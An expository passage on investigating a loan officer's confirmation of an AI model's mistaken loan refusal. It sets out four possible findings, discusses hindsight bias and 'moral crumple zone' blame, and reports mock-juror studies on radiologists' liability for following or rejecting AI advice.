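An organisation can also check whether knowing the outcome biases its investigators. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, showed groups of doctors one case, based on a real investigation, with three endings: a suicide, a homicide and no incident. A bank could give two investigators the same decision record, tell only one of them that the refusal was wrong, and compare their conclusions.

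The interview comes last because the reviewer's memory may have changed. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people who learned an outcome remembered their earlier expectations as closer to that outcome than they had been. A loan officer who now knows about the payslips may sincerely remember having doubts. With the screen already rebuilt, the investigator can ask about particular items on it and compare the answers with the log.

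Jesse Broocker, a defence attorney quoted in *Hard-to-Dispute Evidence Shows EPs Were Not Negligent*, says that a clever opposing lawyer may question a doctor early, commit them to one version of events and then check it against the log. This is a good way to catch liars, but it also catches honest people who say "I always review the transfer notes" when the log shows they skipped them once, in a case where the notes made no difference.

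People forget details while waiting for an interview, so a reasonable compromise is to ask the reviewer for a short written account straight away, before they see any logs, and to hold the full interview at the end. The interview is still necessary because logs usually don't include telephone calls, paper notes or the reasons for a pause. If several AI agents worked on the case, the reviewer's view of which one caused the problem needs particular care. Parakh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, found that people often blamed the wrong agent when the consequences came later.

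### The finding on the loan refusal

The investigator can then reach one of four findings:

- **Informed approval.** The reviewer met the conditions for an informed approval and left signs of having weighed the material facts.
- **Material facts withheld by the system.** At least one material fact was absent, or was hidden where competent reviewers in normal conditions would not look.
- **Facts shown but not assessed.** The facts were visible or easy to find, but the evidence indicates that the reviewer did not weigh them.
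- **Record insufficient.** The surviving evidence fits more than one of the other findings.

In the invented loan refusal, a person who had not heard about the complaint would probably list two material facts. The applicant's employer had paid her in February and March, and the model had not been able to read the payslips that proved it. The payslips were in the panel labelled "Documents (2)", but neither screen showed that the model had failed to read them.

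The officer confirmed the refusal 39 seconds after the recommendation appeared. If the fastest tester needed 15 seconds to open the panel and read both payslips, the officer had time to read them too, but the log shows that the officer never opened them. Workload doesn't explain this either, unless the officer had a lot of other work that day, because 64 cases in eight hours allow seven and a half minutes each.

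The evidence so far could mean either that the officer ignored documents that were one click away, or that nothing on the screen would have given a competent officer a reason to open them. The main reason for refusal read "no salary received in February and March", as if the model had checked all the documents. The officer did check the bank statements, but the salary had gone to another bank, so the statements seemed to confirm the model's mistake.

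The last comparisons determine the finding. Suppose R-112 usually opens documents when the screen reports a problem with them and seldom does otherwise, and 16 of 20 fresh officers also confirm the refusal without opening the panel. Investigators would then find that the system withheld material facts. If 16 of the 20 had instead opened the panel and approved the loan, the same log would support a finding that the officer was shown the facts and did not assess them.

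The table shows how other changes would alter the result.

| Change to the loan record | Finding | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Material facts withheld by the system | Whoever designed and approved the screen |
| The second screen warns "2 documents not read: check before deciding" | Facts shown but not assessed | The officer |
| The same warning, but with 400 cases assigned that day | Facts shown but not assessed | Whoever set the workload |
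| Payslips open for 35 seconds; the officer writes "salary paid into an account we cannot verify" | Informed approval | The officer for the judgement, the bank for its lending rules |
| The bank has lost the screen template and has no screenshot | Record insufficient | The bank, for not keeping them |

With 400 cases, the officer would have had 72 seconds for each one. The finding would stay the same because it describes how the facts were handled, but much of the responsibility would move to the employer. An informed approval can also be a bad decision. If the bank's rules allowed salaries paid elsewhere, an officer who read the payslips and still refused made a mistake that changing the screen would not have prevented.

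None of the four findings fits an officer who read everything, disagreed with the model and had no power to overrule it. The investigator should report such a case separately, as a failure of the employer's process.

The finding is worth keeping separate from the blame because organisations have an interest in merging them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from technological disasters, uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility when a larger system fails. Its example is a nurse blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous advice. The loan officer would be an easy target because their code is beside the word "Confirm".

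### How mock jurors read such records

If the case reaches court, people without technical training may have to interpret the record. Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment on saved AI results, has since tested how the public judges radiologists who used AI. In the first study, published in NEJM AI in 2025 and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 1,334 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality and decided whether the radiologist was liable. In the second, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in Nature Health in 2026, 282 adults judged a brain-bleed case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan.

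| Study | What participants read about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The radiologist used no AI | About 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About a third |
| 2025 | The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| 2026 | The AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result | About 75% (106 of 142) |
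| 2026 | The AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the result | About 53% (74 of 140) |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Participants judged it more harshly when the file contained a correct AI result that the radiologist had rejected, and more leniently when they learned that the AI also makes mistakes. A bank or hospital that gives a court its decision records should therefore include the system's measured error rates, or lay judges may assume that the system is nearly always right.

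Other researchers have found a similar penalty for rejecting advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge, after a patient had come to harm, how reasonable the doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose had been. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American adults rated the choice 5.45 out of 7 if the doctor followed the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. German courts rely on physicians as experts, and the German physicians surveyed gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were similar whether the doctor followed or rejected the advice.

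In all of these studies, people read a short text and answered alone. Real jurors hear witnesses, see the evidence challenged and argue with each other, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The direction of the effect is still a concern for anyone who keeps detailed records. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing with AI have become too severe, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. Because the loan officer agreed with the model, lay judges might treat that officer more gently than a colleague who read every document, overruled the model and was wrong.

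### Whether a first judgement is evidence of care

The 2026 study suggests that recording a judgement before the AI's result appears can protect the person who made it. The extra reading did not help the patient in the study's scenario, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' suggestion that jurors may reward a deliberate process. However, the study did not ask participants for their reasons, and it could not separate the effect of reading the scan before seeing the AI's result from the effect of reading it twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether a double reading helps the radiologist's defence when the AI misses the problem too.

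The researchers expect that an independent first reading would "theoretically" reduce automation bias and improve accuracy. The radiography experiment described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, because wrong AI feedback misled people who had already answered. Hospitals that adopt double reading mainly for legal protection may also get hurried first readings, since a radiologist who knows that the AI's result is coming in ten seconds can enter "normal" and wait for it.

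An investigator can test whether a reviewer's first judgements are informative by comparing many of them with an independent recheck. The comparison has to account for how often the reviewer could be right without reading the applications. If 80 of 100 loan applications deserve approval, an officer who enters "Approve" every time will be right 80 times. If R-112 did that, the "Approve" at 10:42:51 is not evidence about this applicant.

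Suppose instead that R-112's first judgements varied from case to case and matched the recheck in 95 of the 100. Then the "Approve" was probably a real opinion, formed in 44 seconds from the application form and the credit report. It was also correct, but the officer abandoned it 40 seconds later, after opening only the bank statements. The early entry is the best evidence in the record that the red banner changed the officer's mind, though a juror might see it as a sign of diligence.
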